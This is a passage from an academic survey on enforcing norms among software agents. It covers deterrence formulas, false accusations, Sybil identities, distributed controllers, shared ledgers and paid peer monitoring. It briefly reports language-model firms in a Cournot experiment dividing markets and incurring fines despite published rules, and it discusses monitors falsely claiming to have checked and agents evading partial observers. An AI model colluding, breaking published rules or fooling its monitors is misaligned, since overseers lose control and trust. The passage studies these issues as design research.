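One observer can sometimes see the whole of a system whose parts have different owners. In the organ-allocation system that Charpenay and colleagues discuss, the hospitals are separate organisations with conflicting interests, and each may be tempted to misreport a patient's condition. The researchers still assume that the regulators, the Spanish transplant organisation and its Catalan counterpart, can see all the agents' actions, because hospitals already send their requests to the regulators' staff, who then contact other hospitals. They suggest that an institution on the Web can gain a similar position by acting as a proxy, which forwards requests between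 agents and can refuse them. If the institution is only one peer among others, its ability to keep records and impose sanctions depends on the rest of the design. The hospitals accept a common authority because they need it to find organs. Rival firms that can trade without a common authority would have to agree to one, or a regulator would have to require it.

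## How likely and how severe punishment must be

A supervisor that sees only part of a system will miss some violations. It can still give agents a reason to comply, even when they would probably escape detection, if the penalty for being caught is large enough. Economists who study law enforcement have worked out how large the penalty must be for a given chance of detection.

### The deterrence condition

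Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, applies the ordinary economic theory of choice to offenders. People break a rule when they expect more from it than from using the same time and resources in another way. If Y is the income from an offence, S the fine and p the probability of conviction, the expected utility is

EU = p·U(Y − S) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

where U measures how much the offender values a sum of money. Suppose an agent is risk neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average result. If it gains g by violating a norm, and keeps the gain even when punished, its average profit from the violation is g − pS. It has no reason to violate when

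pS ≥ g

For example, a seller's agent in an online fish market can gain 10 euros by packing a cheaper fish than the buyer ordered. If inspectors open one parcel in ten, the fine must be at least 100 euros to deter this. If they open half the parcels, 20 euros is enough. If the market also makes a seller who is caught refund the 10 euros, the 100-euro fine can fall to 90, because the total loss is still 100.

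The probability p depends on every step between the violation and the punishment. If a monitor detects half of all violations, can prove four fifths of those and collects the fine in half of the proven cases, p is only 0.2, and the fine must be 50 euros. Better sensors would not help much in a market where fines are rarely collected.

An average detection rate can also mislead. In Criado and Such's simulations of large buildings with cameras on 40 per cent of the corridors, inference would reduce the necessary fine from 3.2 to 2.5 times the gain, counting only the violations it identified. But the simulated robots moved at random, and agents that know where the cameras are can break the rules elsewhere. Random inspections avoid this problem because agents can't tell in advance which actions the inspectors will check.

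The fine needed to deter an agent also depends on its attitude to risk. If a risk-averse agent owns 100 euros and values money by its square root, a fine of about 79 euros deters it, while a risk-neutral agent would need a fine of 100. Becker shows that a higher fine deters risk-averse offenders more than an equal percentage rise in the probability of conviction, and that the reverse holds for offenders who like risk. Judges commonly report that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. Becker concludes that if they are right, offenders on balance like risk. This evidence concerns people, and a software agent's attitude to risk depends on its design. A firm that runs thousands of agents may be close to risk neutral, since its gains and losses average out.

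Opening one parcel in a hundred and fining violators 1,000 euros deters risk-neutral agents as well as opening one in ten and fining violators 100 euros, and it requires a tenth of the inspections. Becker points out that the cheapest policy would then be to lower the probability of conviction towards zero and raise the fine to match. If this worked without limit, an institution would need to observe almost nothing.

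### Punishing the innocent

One obstacle is that monitors make mistakes. Suppose a compliant agent faces punishment with probability f. Complying now costs it fS on average, so the sanction deters only through the difference between the two probabilities:

(p − f)S ≥ g

With p = 0.5, f = 0.1 and g = 10, the fine must be at least 25 euros instead of 20, and an honest seller pays an average of 2.50 euros a parcel in fines. If its profit before fines is 2 euros a parcel, it does better to leave the market. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, similarly argues that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it reduces what people gain by obeying the law.

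Making inspections rarer without changing their quality lowers both probabilities together. With a tenth as many inspections, p is 0.05, f is 0.01 and the fine must be 250 euros. The honest seller still loses 2.50 euros a parcel on average, but that average now comes from a 1% chance of losing 250 euros, which could ruin a small trader.

Careless inspections do more damage. If p fell to 0.15 while f stayed at 0.1, the fine would have to be 200 euros, and honest sellers would lose an average of 20 euros a parcel, twice what a cheat gains. If p and f were equal, no fine would deter anyone.

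Even a modest error rate can cause most punishments to fall on innocent agents. In a market of 1,000 sellers where 20 cheat, the original rates of 0.5 for cheats and 0.1 for honest sellers would lead to fines for about 10 cheats and 98 honest sellers. As fines deter more cheating, the share that falls on honest sellers grows, and if nobody cheated, every fine would be a mistake.

Kaplow and Shavell (1992), in *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability*, examine how errors, and efforts to reduce them, affect the best probability and size of sanctions. Hearings can reduce errors. Muller and Vercouter's lie detector lets an accused agent try to clear itself, and the fish market could do the same. Suppose its hearings overturned four fifths of the wrongful fines and mistakenly overturned a tenth of the correct ones. Then p would fall to 0.45 and f to 0.02. The market would punish fewer cheats,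 but a fine of any given size would deter cheating better, so about 23 euros would be enough, and an honest seller would lose only 47 cents a parcel on average.

### Limits on the size of a sanction

An institution can take from an agent only what the agent has and the institution can reach. If the market can take only a seller's deposit of 50 euros, a fine of 100 euros collects only 50, and inspectors must catch at least one substitution in five. The market could demand larger deposits, but Lopes Cardoso (2010), in *Electronic Institutions with Normative Environments for Agent-based E-contracting*, notes that some agents cannot provide them and will stay out.

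A deposit also deters less when an agent can commit many violations before anyone reacts. Suppose a seller has a deposit of 100 euros and sends out 20 substituted parcels in one morning, gaining 200 euros. If inspectors open one parcel in ten, they have about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of catching at least one. But the seller can lose only 100 euros, so cheating is still profitable. To deter it, the market would have to hold 100 euros for every parcel still open to inspection, or delay payment until the inspectors have finished. This matters for software, which can act many times before a person reads the first report.

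Punishing minor violations as heavily as major ones creates a different problem. Stigler observes that a thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars might as well take 5,000. Suppose a seller has run out of the fish it promised. It would gain 60 euros by sending a cheaper fish and 75 by sending an empty box. If inspectors catch half of all violations and either one costs the seller its deposit of 100 euros, the average profit is 10 euros from the cheaper fish and 25 from the empty box, so the seller sends the empty box. If the market cut the fine for substitution to 60 euros, the average profit from the cheaper fish would rise to 30 euros. The seller would still commit a violation, but it would choose the less harmful one.

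When the penalty for the worst violations already takes everything an agent has, only better detection can deter those violations further. Stigler says that states pursue people more tenaciously for larger crimes. The fish market could likewise investigate every report of an empty box but check the quality of only a sample of parcels.

An institution should not always deter every violation. Becker asks how many offences a society should permit, and weighs the offender's gain against the harm to others. Stigler doubts that societies place any value on what a murderer or arsonist gains, but his objection is weaker for broken contracts. If a delivery agent drops a routine job to carry urgent medicine, its gain may reflect a benefit to somebody else. An institution that wants to allow this can set pS equal to the harm done instead of the agent's gain. Agents then violate the norm only when they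 gain more than others lose, but the institution has to estimate the harm to set the fine.

### Returning under a new name

In an open system, the hardest limit on punishment is that an agent can leave and return as someone else. Let C be everything this costs it, including the registration fee, any deposit it forfeits and the value of the good reputation it gives up. The agent would rather lose C than pay a larger fine, so a sanction above C adds nothing. Leaving false alarms aside, the institution needs

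p ≥ g/C

With g = 10 and C = 40, the market must catch at least a quarter of violations, however large the official fine. With C = 5, the formula would require a probability of 2, which is impossible. When new identities are this cheap, even a global view that covers every seller continuously would not deter cheating.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculate how much a community that relies on reputation loses when people can easily get new identities. In their model, a large population of players meets in random pairs each period. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each, and two who defect earn nothing. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other loses 1. Everybody can look up the full history of an identifier. In each period a fraction α of the players leaves, and newcomers replace them.

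With permanent identifiers, players can sustain cooperation by defecting only against those who misbehaved in the previous period. With free identifiers this fails, because a player can defect, collect a payoff of 2 and return as a newcomer, whom the others treat well. The players could threaten to stop cooperating after any defection, but then one accidental defection would end cooperation for everyone.

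What survives occasional mistakes is an arrangement in which newcomers pay dues. Established players sometimes defect against a newcomer, who must cooperate anyway. A cheat that changes its name has to pay the dues again, which removes the profit from cheating. In a large population with few mistakes, the average payoff per period is

1 − α/(2 − α)

The dues reduce the community's total payoff to about 5 per cent below what full cooperation would yield if a tenth of the players leave in each period, and about 14 per cent below if a quarter leave. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does substantially better. The loss could be considerable among software agents, which developers can create and delete in seconds.

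Dues for newcomers take many forms. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices. When strangers trade cards for the game Magic by post, the one without a reputation sends first and takes the risk. An entry fee has the same effect and needs no judge, whereas someone has to decide when to confiscate a bond. But a fee high enough to deter rich players keeps poor ones out. In Friedman and Resnick's example, money matters a hundred times more to a poor player than to a rich one.

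Friedman and Resnick prefer what they call once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. A trusted intermediary gives each person at most one such identifier for each community, and members distrust anybody who arrives without one, so people cannot escape a bad record by taking a new name. The intermediary need not know which identifier belongs to whom, which protects people's privacy. Friedman and Resnick compare the method to signing a sealed envelope that contains carbon paper. The applicant puts a letter with a new identifier inside and signs the outside. The intermediary checks the name, confirms that this person has not applied before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter. The applicant can then show the signed letter under the new identifier.

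### Who certifies identities

The intermediary has to establish that two applications come from two people. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, argues that a large distributed system cannot do this without a logically central authority, except under unrealistic conditions. Without an authority, a participant can test newcomers only by setting them a task that one machine could not perform for two identities, such as a hard computational puzzle. Douceur proves that such tests have four weaknesses:

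- An attacker with 1,000 times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as 1,000 participants.
- If the tests do not all take place at the same time, one machine can pass them in succession and collect any number of identities.
- If existing members can vouch for new ones, a large enough group of attackers can vouch for identities that do not exist.
- If members who vouch for others do not coordinate when they test, even a weak attacker can obtain several identities.

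Multiple identities undermine monitoring as well as punishment. The quotas for the three farms allowed each observer to read a single meter, but a farm that registered twice could claim two quotas. The farms could then drain the river while every observer reported compliance. Checking a norm about one agent therefore requires only local observation of conduct, but it also depends on no agent being registered twice, which is a fact about the whole membership.

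This does require something central, but for a narrower purpose than the objection describes. A registry has to record who has joined, but not what the members do, and Friedman and Resnick's envelope even prevents it from linking names to conduct. The authority can also be implicit. Douceur mentions systems that identify machines by internet address, and so rely on the organisation that allocates the addresses, and others that use keys built into the hardware.

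Certifying identities is easier to recommend than to carry out. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, about half of the papers it covers either propose certification or state the problem without solving it, and Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each participant receives only one certificate. Ford and Strauss suggest "pseudonym parties", where each person gets a single online persona by attending in person. They argue that accountability usually fails because identities are disposable, not because people are anonymous.

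A software agent cannot attend a party, and its owner can copy it at will. A permanent identifier for each agent would therefore achieve little unless it was also linked to the person or firm responsible for the agent. Most organisations surveyed by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata lacked a complete link of this kind even internally. With such a link, C becomes the cost of obtaining a new owner. This may be very high for a private person, but a company can set up a subsidiary, so the registry would also have to check who controls the firms it lists.

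### Fines that adjust to violations

An institution rarely knows what agents gain by breaking a rule, so it cannot calculate the right fine. Lopes Cardoso, who worked with Eugénio Oliveira at the University of Porto, designed an institution that finds the fine by trial and error. Each obligation in a contract has its own fine, which starts at zero. After each round, the institution raises the fine by 0.1 if too many agents violated the obligation and otherwise lowers it by 0.01. Of the agents who reach the obligation in a round, it tolerates violations by about 10 per cent if all agents reach it and about 25 per cent if only a few do.

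Lopes Cardoso tested the design on 10,000 simulated agents over 1,000 rounds. Meeting an obligation cost an agent 10 units and gave its partner 12. The agents differed in risk tolerance, which determined the largest fine an agent would accept when signing a contract, and in social awareness, which determined how much profit it would give up to keep its word. An agent at the midpoint of both scales would sign contracts with fines of up to 10 units and forgo up to 10 units of profit.

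The institution raised the fines until violations fell to the tolerated level. The fines then fluctuated slightly as it kept trying to lower them. When agents planned several steps ahead, high fines on later obligations made fines on earlier ones unnecessary, and those fell to zero. The institution had no instructions about this connection and adjusted each fine separately. More socially aware populations needed lower fines. The method failed when most agents had both low risk tolerance and low social awareness. The fines deterred most agents from signing but were too small to make those who signed comply.

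The simulation assumes that the institution detects every violation and takes each fine from a deposit. With partial detection, the same rule could move fines in the wrong direction. Suppose 20 per cent of agents violate an obligation and the institution detects 30 per cent of the violations. It would see a violation rate of 6 per cent, below its limit, and lower the fine, although weaker detection requires a higher one. To correct this, it would need a separate estimate of the share of violations it misses, for example from thorough audits of a random sample of contracts.

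### Whether agents respond as the formula assumes

Lopes Cardoso's agents respond to fines because their decision rules compare costs with fines. Other agents may not know the probability or the size of a sanction. Polinsky and Shavell's *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005) lists imperfect knowledge of both among the complications that the basic theory leaves out. Becker denies that his approach requires perfect knowledge or instant calculation, but a sanction can still fail to deter an agent that misjudges the probability of punishment.

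The problem is greater for an agent that learns only from its own results. Suppose it violates a norm ten times, gaining 10 euros each time. If each violation carries a one-in-ten chance of a 100-euro fine, the agent has a 35 per cent chance of escaping punishment all ten times, and it might conclude that violations are never punished. If each carries a one-in-two chance of a 20-euro fine, the chance of escaping every time is about 0.1 per cent. The expected fine is the same in both cases, but the agent would learn much faster from frequent small fines. Announcing the inspection rate could make this learning unnecessary, provided that the agent takes the announcement into account.

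Language models can read such announcements but may not act on them. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' Cournot experiment, firms incurred fines even though the rules were published. The lowest fine was less than twice what a firm gained in a round by dividing the market, so the formula predicts that it would deter a firm only if the firm expected to be fined at least 57 per cent of the time. The experiment does not show what the firms expected, and it did not vary the probability and size of the fines separately. A direct test would give some models a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 100 and others an even chance of a fine of 20. If the models weigh sanctions as the formula assumes, both groups should break the rules equally often. A designer who doubts that they would has reason to choose more frequent detection and smaller fines, which means observing more than the formula requires.

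## Dividing the supervisor's work among trusted observers

An institution's designer can detect more violations by adding observers instead of building one that sees everything. Some designs give every agent its own observer. Others assign an observer to each activity, such as an auction, or to each place, such as a stretch of road. No observer then sees everything, so the designer must decide what information the observers share with one another, and the agents have to trust many observers instead of one.

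### One law and a controller for each agent

In *Law-Governed Interaction*, Minsky and Ungureanu describe a system in which a group of agents shares one set of rules, called the law, and each agent has its own controller. Every controller holds a copy of the law and a short record about its agent, such as the agent's role or remaining budget. The agent cannot edit this record. A message between two agents passes through the sender's controller and then the recipient's, and each controller applies the law when the message arrives.

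The controller may base its decision only on the event and its own record. It can take only local steps, such as changing the record, or blocking, altering or forwarding the message. A controller can therefore decide without consulting anyone, whereas a governor in AMELI has to pass a bid to the scene manager.

The main example is a database that many clients share. Each query uses one unit of a client's budget, and a client with no budget cannot send queries. One member of the group, the regulator, hands out budget, and clients can pass theirs to one another. When client A gives client B five units, A's controller checks that A has them, subtracts them from A's record and forwards the transfer. B's controller then adds five to B's record. Nobody keeps a list of all the budgets, but clients cannot create units, so they cannot send more queries than the regulator has allowed.

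The transfer shows that under this method a change in one controller's record can affect another's, as long as a message carries the change. Testerink (2017) writes in *Decentralized Runtime Norm Enforcement* that it cannot.

Controllers can also act when their agents do nothing. In an extended version of the law, a client that sends no query for ten seconds loses its unused budget, which its controller returns to the regulator. AMELI could only remind a buyer of a debt, but here the controller can meet the obligation itself because the budget exists only in the controller's record. Another rule restores A's budget if the transfer to B fails. This is safe only if A's controller can be sure that the transfer never arrived. If the transfer arrived but the confirmation was lost, both clients would have the five units.

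Joining the group is voluntary, but if the database accepts only messages sent under the law, clients must join to use it. The sender's controller attaches a digital fingerprint of its law to each message, and the recipient's controller checks that it matches its own law. A component called the secretary keeps the law and the list of members and supplies their addresses, but messages between members do not pass through it, so the group has a central registry but no central observer. An owner gains little here by registering twice, because new members start with a budget of zero.

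### Which norms fit this design

Minsky and Ungureanu say that the method works best for rules that are "naturally local", meaning that applying them to one agent requires little or no knowledge of the others. Transferable budgets allow some shared limits to be enforced locally too. If the three farms on the river shared ten units of water budget and could trade them, their controllers would hold the total to ten however the farms divided it. Only the buyer's and seller's controllers would need to record a trade.

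The method also deals with the buyer who has 3,000 euros and bids 2,000 in each of two trade rooms at once. Both bids pass through the buyer's controller, which handles its agent's messages one at a time. If the law sets money aside for each bid, the controller will refuse the second.

Budgets don't help when there is no fixed quantity to divide. For example, a market might forbid any seller from making more than half of all sales. Each seller's limit then depends on what the others have sold, so a controller that observes only its own agent cannot calculate it.

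For such rules, Minsky and Ungureanu propose a law that makes every controller forward its agent's messages to one member, the coordinator, which keeps the full history and decides. They rightly conclude that their method can enforce any rule that a central coordinator can, but in these cases it does so by restoring the central observer. The controllers remain useful because they can limit how many messages each agent sends, so an overactive agent can't flood the coordinator. In the market example, they could also report only the number of sales, so the coordinator could check the rule without seeing prices or customers.

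Neither arrangement covers conduct that doesn't appear in messages, including, as Minsky and Ungureanu acknowledge, whatever happens inside an agent.

Minsky (2007), in *Decentralized Regulation of Distributed Systems*, claims that the approach scales even for a wide range of rules that depend on earlier events. Minsky (2014), in *Bracing Heterogeneous Distribted Systems via Built-in Frameworks*, proposes a decentralised framework that also controls messages between a system and its environment, whatever code the system's components run.

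### What trustworthy controllers cost

A controller can run on its agent's own machine or elsewhere, and the choice affects speed and security. Minsky and Ungureanu calculated the delay by assuming that a message between distant networks takes 100 milliseconds, that a controller takes 1 millisecond to apply the law, and that a central coordinator takes 2. The table shows how much longer a supervised message takes than an unsupervised one.

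| Arrangement | Extra time per message |
|---|---|
| Each controller on its agent's machine | About 2% |
| One central coordinator | About 100% |
| One distant controller shared by sender and recipient | About 100% |
| Separate controllers on distant trusted machines | About 200% |

The figure of 2 per cent applies when the designer is mainly worried about mistakes, such as a bug in an agent or an owner's ignorance of the law. Most of the paper concerns such violations. Owners who want to cheat could tamper with a controller on their own machine, so Minsky and Ungureanu recommend controllers that a trusted authority maintains. These controllers also have to sign their messages so that other controllers can recognise them. So in an open system full of strangers, the realistic comparison is between 200 per cent for separate controllers and 100 per cent for a central coordinator.

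In exchange, the institution gains capacity. A central coordinator that takes 2 milliseconds to process each message becomes congested above 500 messages a second. If n agents have separate controllers and send equally many messages, the combined limit is about 500n messages a second. An agent that sends too many messages clogs its own controller and may delay its partners, whereas under a central coordinator it would slow everyone down.

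These limits also come from the assumed timings. The controllers that Minsky and Ungureanu tested took about 3.5 milliseconds to process an event and handled 290 to 390 events a second. Each message causes two events, one at the sender's controller and one at the recipient's. The real capacity was therefore lower, although it would still grow with the number of controllers.

### Controllers that report to their neighbours

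The controllers in the file-sharing network of Grizard and colleagues observe messages and report what they find, but unlike Minsky and Ungureanu's controllers, they can't stop a message. They form a second network, the overlay, in which two controllers are neighbours exactly when their agents are. Each controller keeps a reputation value between 0 and 1 for every neighbour of its agent. An agent may request these values and the rules from its own controller, but it doesn't have to.

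When agent A sends a search to its neighbour B, supervision works as follows:

1. The search carries a number that limits how far it may travel. If the number is greater than 1 and B's controller regards A as trustworthy, B must pass the search on to its own neighbours with the number reduced by one.
2. B's controller, which observes everything B sends and receives, checks whether B does so.
3. B's controller reports the result to A's controller, which raises B's reputation by 0.01 for compliance or lowers it by 0.02 for a violation.
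4. If B's reputation falls below 0.5, A removes B from its neighbours. It no longer answers or forwards B's searches and sends B none.

Requiring A to be trustworthy protects agents that take part in punishment. Without this requirement, an agent would lose reputation for refusing to serve a bad neighbour.

Each report describes one agent's response to one search, so no controller needs to know about the rest of the network. The rule suits this arrangement because B's own messages contain all the evidence. But the overlay must carry a report for every search the rule covers, even when the agent complies, because compliance also changes an agent's reputation.

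Grizard and colleagues tested the design in a simulation of 50 agents over 15 cycles. Each agent had two to five neighbours and owned 5 to 10 files from a set of 100. In every cycle it searched for three to five files, and each search could travel two steps. Reputations started at 0.8. All the agents obeyed the rule for five cycles, then one began dropping half of its neighbours' searches.

Around cycle 9, neighbours began to remove the violator, and it received fewer of the files it wanted. By cycle 11 it received none, and by cycle 12 no agent was forwarding its searches. The exclusion was permanent, because an agent without neighbours has no searches to forward and so cannot earn back its reputation. Grizard and colleagues note that a designer could include a way to forgive violators.

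The published settings do not explain why exclusion took only four cycles. An agent that drops half the searches it receives loses an average of 0.005 reputation per search, so it would need about 60 searches from one neighbour to fall from 0.8 to 0.5. At three to five searches per cycle, that would take at least 12 cycles. Some other traffic may have counted towards reputation, but the paper does not report this.

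The settings also leave room for moderate cheating. One violation cancels two acts of compliance, so an agent could drop just under a third of its neighbours' searches indefinitely without, on average, losing reputation. A larger penalty would leave less room for cheating, but it would also make honest agents more vulnerable to mistaken reports.

The experiment had only one violator, so it cannot show how well the overlay would work against many, or against violators that protect one another. The controllers made no mistakes, and Grizard and colleagues left the case of agents joining and leaving the system to future work. An excluded agent that found new neighbours might start again with a reputation of 0.8 with each of them, unless its old neighbours' controllers had passed on its reputation. The design allows controllers to share reputations, but the experiment does not test whether sharing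 them would stop a violator that moves around.

The result also depends on honest controllers. Grizard and colleagues assume that a trusted third party deploys them, and suggest that internet providers could host them. This assumption is important because only B's own controller can catch B. A's controller can observe A sending the search to B, but not what B does next. If B's owner corrupted B's controller, B could drop every search and keep a perfect reputation.

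The other controllers could catch B dropping a search by comparing records. A's controller has a record of the search going to B, and the controllers of B's other neighbours have records of what those neighbours received from B. If none of the neighbours received the search, B probably dropped it. Checking every search this way would multiply the number of reports, but the controllers could check a random sample.

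Someone also has to appoint whoever runs the controllers. Noriega and colleagues point out that participants who are otherwise equal can elect a governor to enforce rules they have made together. The participants still have to trust the governor, though the election gives them a say in who it is.

### Observers that ask one another for facts

Some violations are visible only to observers who pool what they know. Testerink's example is a motorway with a priority lane. When traffic is heavy, only cars with a permit may use the lane, and other drivers who use it receive a fine. Four bodies share the work. Two of them each monitor one stretch of road, another keeps the list of permits, and another keeps the register of fines. For the first stretch, the norm and its sanction are:

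d₁ ∧ p₁ ∧ ¬permit → v

v → fine

Driving in the priority lane without a permit when traffic is dense is a violation that leads to a fine. The body that monitors the road can see the traffic and which lane a car is in, but not whether it has a permit, so it asks the permit office about that one car. If the car has no permit, the monitoring body reports the violation to the register, which issues the fine. The permit office doesn't need to know how heavy the traffic is, and the register doesn't need access to the road cameras.

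Testerink separates the two kinds of message in this example: facts about the world, such as whether a car has a permit, and reports of violations. A designer can restrict who may send each kind to whom, which matters when the facts include people's movements. A network can enforce a norm if it meets two conditions:

- Some body can establish all the relevant facts, either alone or by asking those it has links to.
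- That body can impose the sanction, alone or with their help, or can report the violation to another body that can.

The designer can check both conditions before the system starts. Giving each norm to exactly one body saves work, but giving it to two keeps the norm in force if one of them fails. More observers cost more to install. Criado and Such note that traffic authorities put speed radars in only a few critical places because of the expense. Expense was one reason Criado and Such chose to infer unobserved actions instead of adding monitors.

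Rules about sequences of events require more communication. In another of Testerink's examples, a car that passes location 1 while there is a jam at location 2 must go through location 3 before it leaves at location 5. The monitor at location 5 detects the car leaving but has no information about its route or whether there was a jam at location 2 when the car passed location 1.

Testerink compares two ways to get the missing facts to a monitor that can decide. In Bauer and Falcone's method, all the monitors start with the same rule, written in temporal logic. Each monitor simplifies the rule using what it has seen and sends the unresolved part to another, so every monitor must be able to contact every other. In Testerink's method, monitors pass on the observations themselves, along links that must not form a loop, and different monitors can check different rules. *Norm Monitoring Through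 Observation Sharing*, by Testerink, Dastani and Meyer, also describes a network of monitors that share observations.

Under Testerink's method, a violation may go undetected for as long as an observation takes to cross the network. If that takes three steps, the verdict on the car may come three steps after it has left. The delay hardly matters when the sanction is a fine sent by post, but to block violators, a barrier at the exit would have to hold every car until the observations had come in. Sharing observations therefore suits enforcement better than regimentation, unless the agents can tolerate the delay.

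Imposing the consequences can also require coordination, which Testerink, Dastani and Bulling (2016) address in *Distributed Controllers for Norm Enforcement*. According to Testerink's thesis, controllers working at the same time may try to change the system in conflicting ways, a difficulty that pure monitors don't have. One motorway controller might close a lane just as its neighbour directs traffic into it. Two monitors can safely record the same violation, but controllers have to agree before they act or follow a fixed rule about whose decision prevails.

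### Passing obligations between activities

An institution can also divide supervision by activity instead of by agent or place. *Normative Regulation of Open Multi-agent Systems* (García-Camino, 2010) gives the example of a wire factory that holds an auction to buy copper. A winning supplier has to deliver the promised amount by the end of the week, but delivery is a separate activity that may run on a different computer. Winning the auction must therefore create an obligation in the delivery activity.

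Gaertner and colleagues proposed a solution called a normative structure, which Vasconcelos and colleagues later extended. As Testerink describes it, each activity has a record of what its participants have said and of their current obligations, permissions and prohibitions. Rules connect the activities, so that an event in one can add or remove an entry in another's record. In the copper example, the auction would send the delivery activity only the supplier's name, the quantity and the deadline. The component that supervises deliveries would not need the other bidders' names or prices.

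Unlike AMELI's governors, a normative structure can apply a norm triggered by a conversation between other agents, because the activity where the conversation took place sends out the result. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest adding agents to AMELI's layer of governors and managers to run the connecting rules.

Dividing the work creates a new problem, because obligations and prohibitions from different activities can contradict one another. García-Camino describes an auction in which one norm allows all suppliers to bid and another bars the supplier ShiningCopper because it has missed delivery deadlines. If ShiningCopper bids, the auction's supervisor has to decide whether to accept the bid or punish the supplier. Testerink reports that finding all such conflicts in advance has proved computationally intractable, so the system has to resolve them as they arise.

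An activity must also be able to rely on what others send it. A false report of a missed deadline would shut ShiningCopper out of the auction, and nothing in the auction's own record would disprove it. In a related model by Cliffe and colleagues, which Testerink also reviews, one institution can change the facts in another only if the designer has given it that power. This limits which components can do such damage, although one with the power could still misuse it.

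### A record that everyone can read

A designer can let all the observers read the same record instead of deciding which observer tells what to whom. Tomašev and colleagues (2025) proposed shared activity ledgers for economies of agents. In a shared ledger, many participants hold copies of the same list and add entries by an agreed procedure. Nobody can change an entry unnoticed, because the altered copy would no longer match the others.

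The ledger has no single keeper, so an offender would have to corrupt many of the participants who maintain it to delete or invent evidence. Those participants must therefore be separate people or firms, not false identities controlled by one owner.

A ledger also puts all its entries in one order that everyone accepts. The market can use that order to decide which of two buyers gets the last box of fish, whereas separate controllers could decide this only if both claims passed through one of them. As with Lamport's counters, this order may differ from the order in which the agents acted, so the market would need a rule that the ledger's order counts.

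The work of keeping the ledger grows quickly with the number of agents. If 1,000 agents each make ten entries a minute and every agent keeps a full copy, the network has to deliver 10 million entries a minute, compared with 10,000 for a central collector. A smaller group of keepers would reduce the load, but the other agents would have to trust it.

A ledger that every participant can read in full also gives them all the global view that the other designs avoid, at least of the actions recorded in it. This is evidence against the claim that nobody can see the whole of a decentralised system, but the view depends on participants agreeing to record what they do. They might well refuse, since a firm that would not show its order book to a regulator has even less reason to show it to its competitors.

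Full visibility could also make some violations easier. If the ledger listed every sale, two firms that had divided a market could each check immediately whether the other was keeping to the arrangement, which would make collusion more stable. The regulator would see the same sales, but it would still have to prove that the firms had coordinated.

A compromise is to publish only a digital fingerprint of each record and leave the record itself with the parties. If a buyer and a seller later disagree, they can show the contract to a judge, who checks it against the fingerprint. Their competitors learn very little. But an observer can no longer use the ledger to look for violations, because it contains no prices or quantities. To enforce a limit on market share, the institution would still need all the firms to disclose their sales to someone.

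## Leaving monitoring and punishment to the agents

Somebody has to run and pay for a trusted observer. An institution can avoid this by letting the agents monitor and punish one another, but agents that pursue their own goals need a reason to do the work. Checking another agent's conduct takes computing time, and punishing that agent can mean giving up a profitable deal, while everyone shares the benefit.

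### Paying agents to check one another

In *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016), Alechina, Halpern and colleagues design a payment scheme for a website where many agents post content. Some posts violate a norm, for example by being defamatory or containing copyrighted images. An agent must spend one token to post, and it earns tokens by finding bad posts. Tokens have no other use.

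In the simpler version of the scheme, violations are accidental. A fixed share b of posts is bad, and the agents that submit them don't realise it. Each post goes through four steps:

1. The agent that wants to post pays one token to another agent, chosen at random from those below a maximum holding.
2. It asks for a monitor. Every agent with fewer than k tokens volunteers, and a random draw selects one.
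3. The monitor checks the post. If the post is good, it appears on the site.
4. If the post is bad, the monitor discards it and receives 1/b tokens from another randomly chosen agent that has at least that many.

If a fifth of posts are bad, the reward for finding one is five tokens. A monitor therefore earns an average of one token per check, which is the price of a post.

The agents pay one another so that the number of tokens stays constant. If the institution paid the rewards itself, a run of lucky finds would add tokens and a run of bad luck would drain them. With too many tokens, hardly anyone would need to earn more, and nobody would volunteer. With too few, agents often couldn't pay to post.

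Alechina and colleagues prove that the scheme can fully enforce the norm. If there are enough agents and they care enough about future posts, there is a threshold k at which monitors check every post and no agent can gain more than a negligible amount by behaving differently. The monitor checks each post before it appears, so the agents carry out regimentation themselves. But the outcome in which nobody volunteers and every post appears unchecked is also stable, so the designer has to announce the threshold and persuade enough agents to adopt it.

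### Deliberate violations

Now suppose that agents choose what to submit. A good post is worth 1 to the agent that submits it, and a bad post is worth κ > 1, or nothing if a monitor catches it. Alechina and colleagues prove that full enforcement cannot then be a stable outcome.

The proof is by contradiction. If monitors caught every bad post, no agent would submit one, because a good post would earn more. Monitors would then find nothing and earn nothing, so they would stop checking, or claim to have checked when they hadn't. But if nobody checks, agents do better by submitting bad posts.

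The argument depends on paying monitors only for what they find. A fixed wage would avoid this problem, but somebody would then have to make sure that the monitors did the work. An institution could also plant bad posts, so that monitors had something to find even when every agent complied.

Alechina and colleagues' remedy is to accept a small number of violations. After an agent has submitted its post, a random draw decides whether anyone will check it, with probability

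1 − 1/κ

If κ = 2, monitors check half of all posts. A bad post then earns 2 half the time and nothing the other half, so it averages 1, the same as a good post. If κ = 10, monitors must check nine posts in ten. The rate is high because an agent that is caught loses only the post. A fine would allow fewer checks, but the scheme is meant for systems where an agent can leave and return under another name instead of paying.

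At this rate of checking, agents have no reason to prefer bad posts, but they have no reason to prefer good ones either. The designer therefore chooses a tolerable share of bad posts, β*, pays monitors 1/β* tokens for each one they find, and steers the agents towards that share. If monitors find that a share β of posts is bad, the probability of a check becomes

1 − β*/(βκ)

Suppose κ = 2 and the designer tolerates 5 per cent of posts being bad. The reward is 20 tokens, and at that rate monitors check half the posts. If the share of bad posts rises to 10 per cent, they check 75 per cent of posts, which makes bad posts unprofitable. If it falls to 4 per cent, they check only 37.5 per cent, and bad posts become profitable again. The scheme needs some violations, because without them nobody would have a reason to monitor. At the target rate, half of the bad posts go unchecked and appear on the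 site, which amounts to 2.5 per cent of all posts.

In theory, the designer can set the tolerated share as low as it likes, but in practice the size of the reward limits how low it can go. With 1,000 agents and 2,000 tokens, a tolerated share of 0.1 per cent would require a reward of 1,000 tokens. That is half of all the tokens, and one agent would have to hold that many to pay the reward.

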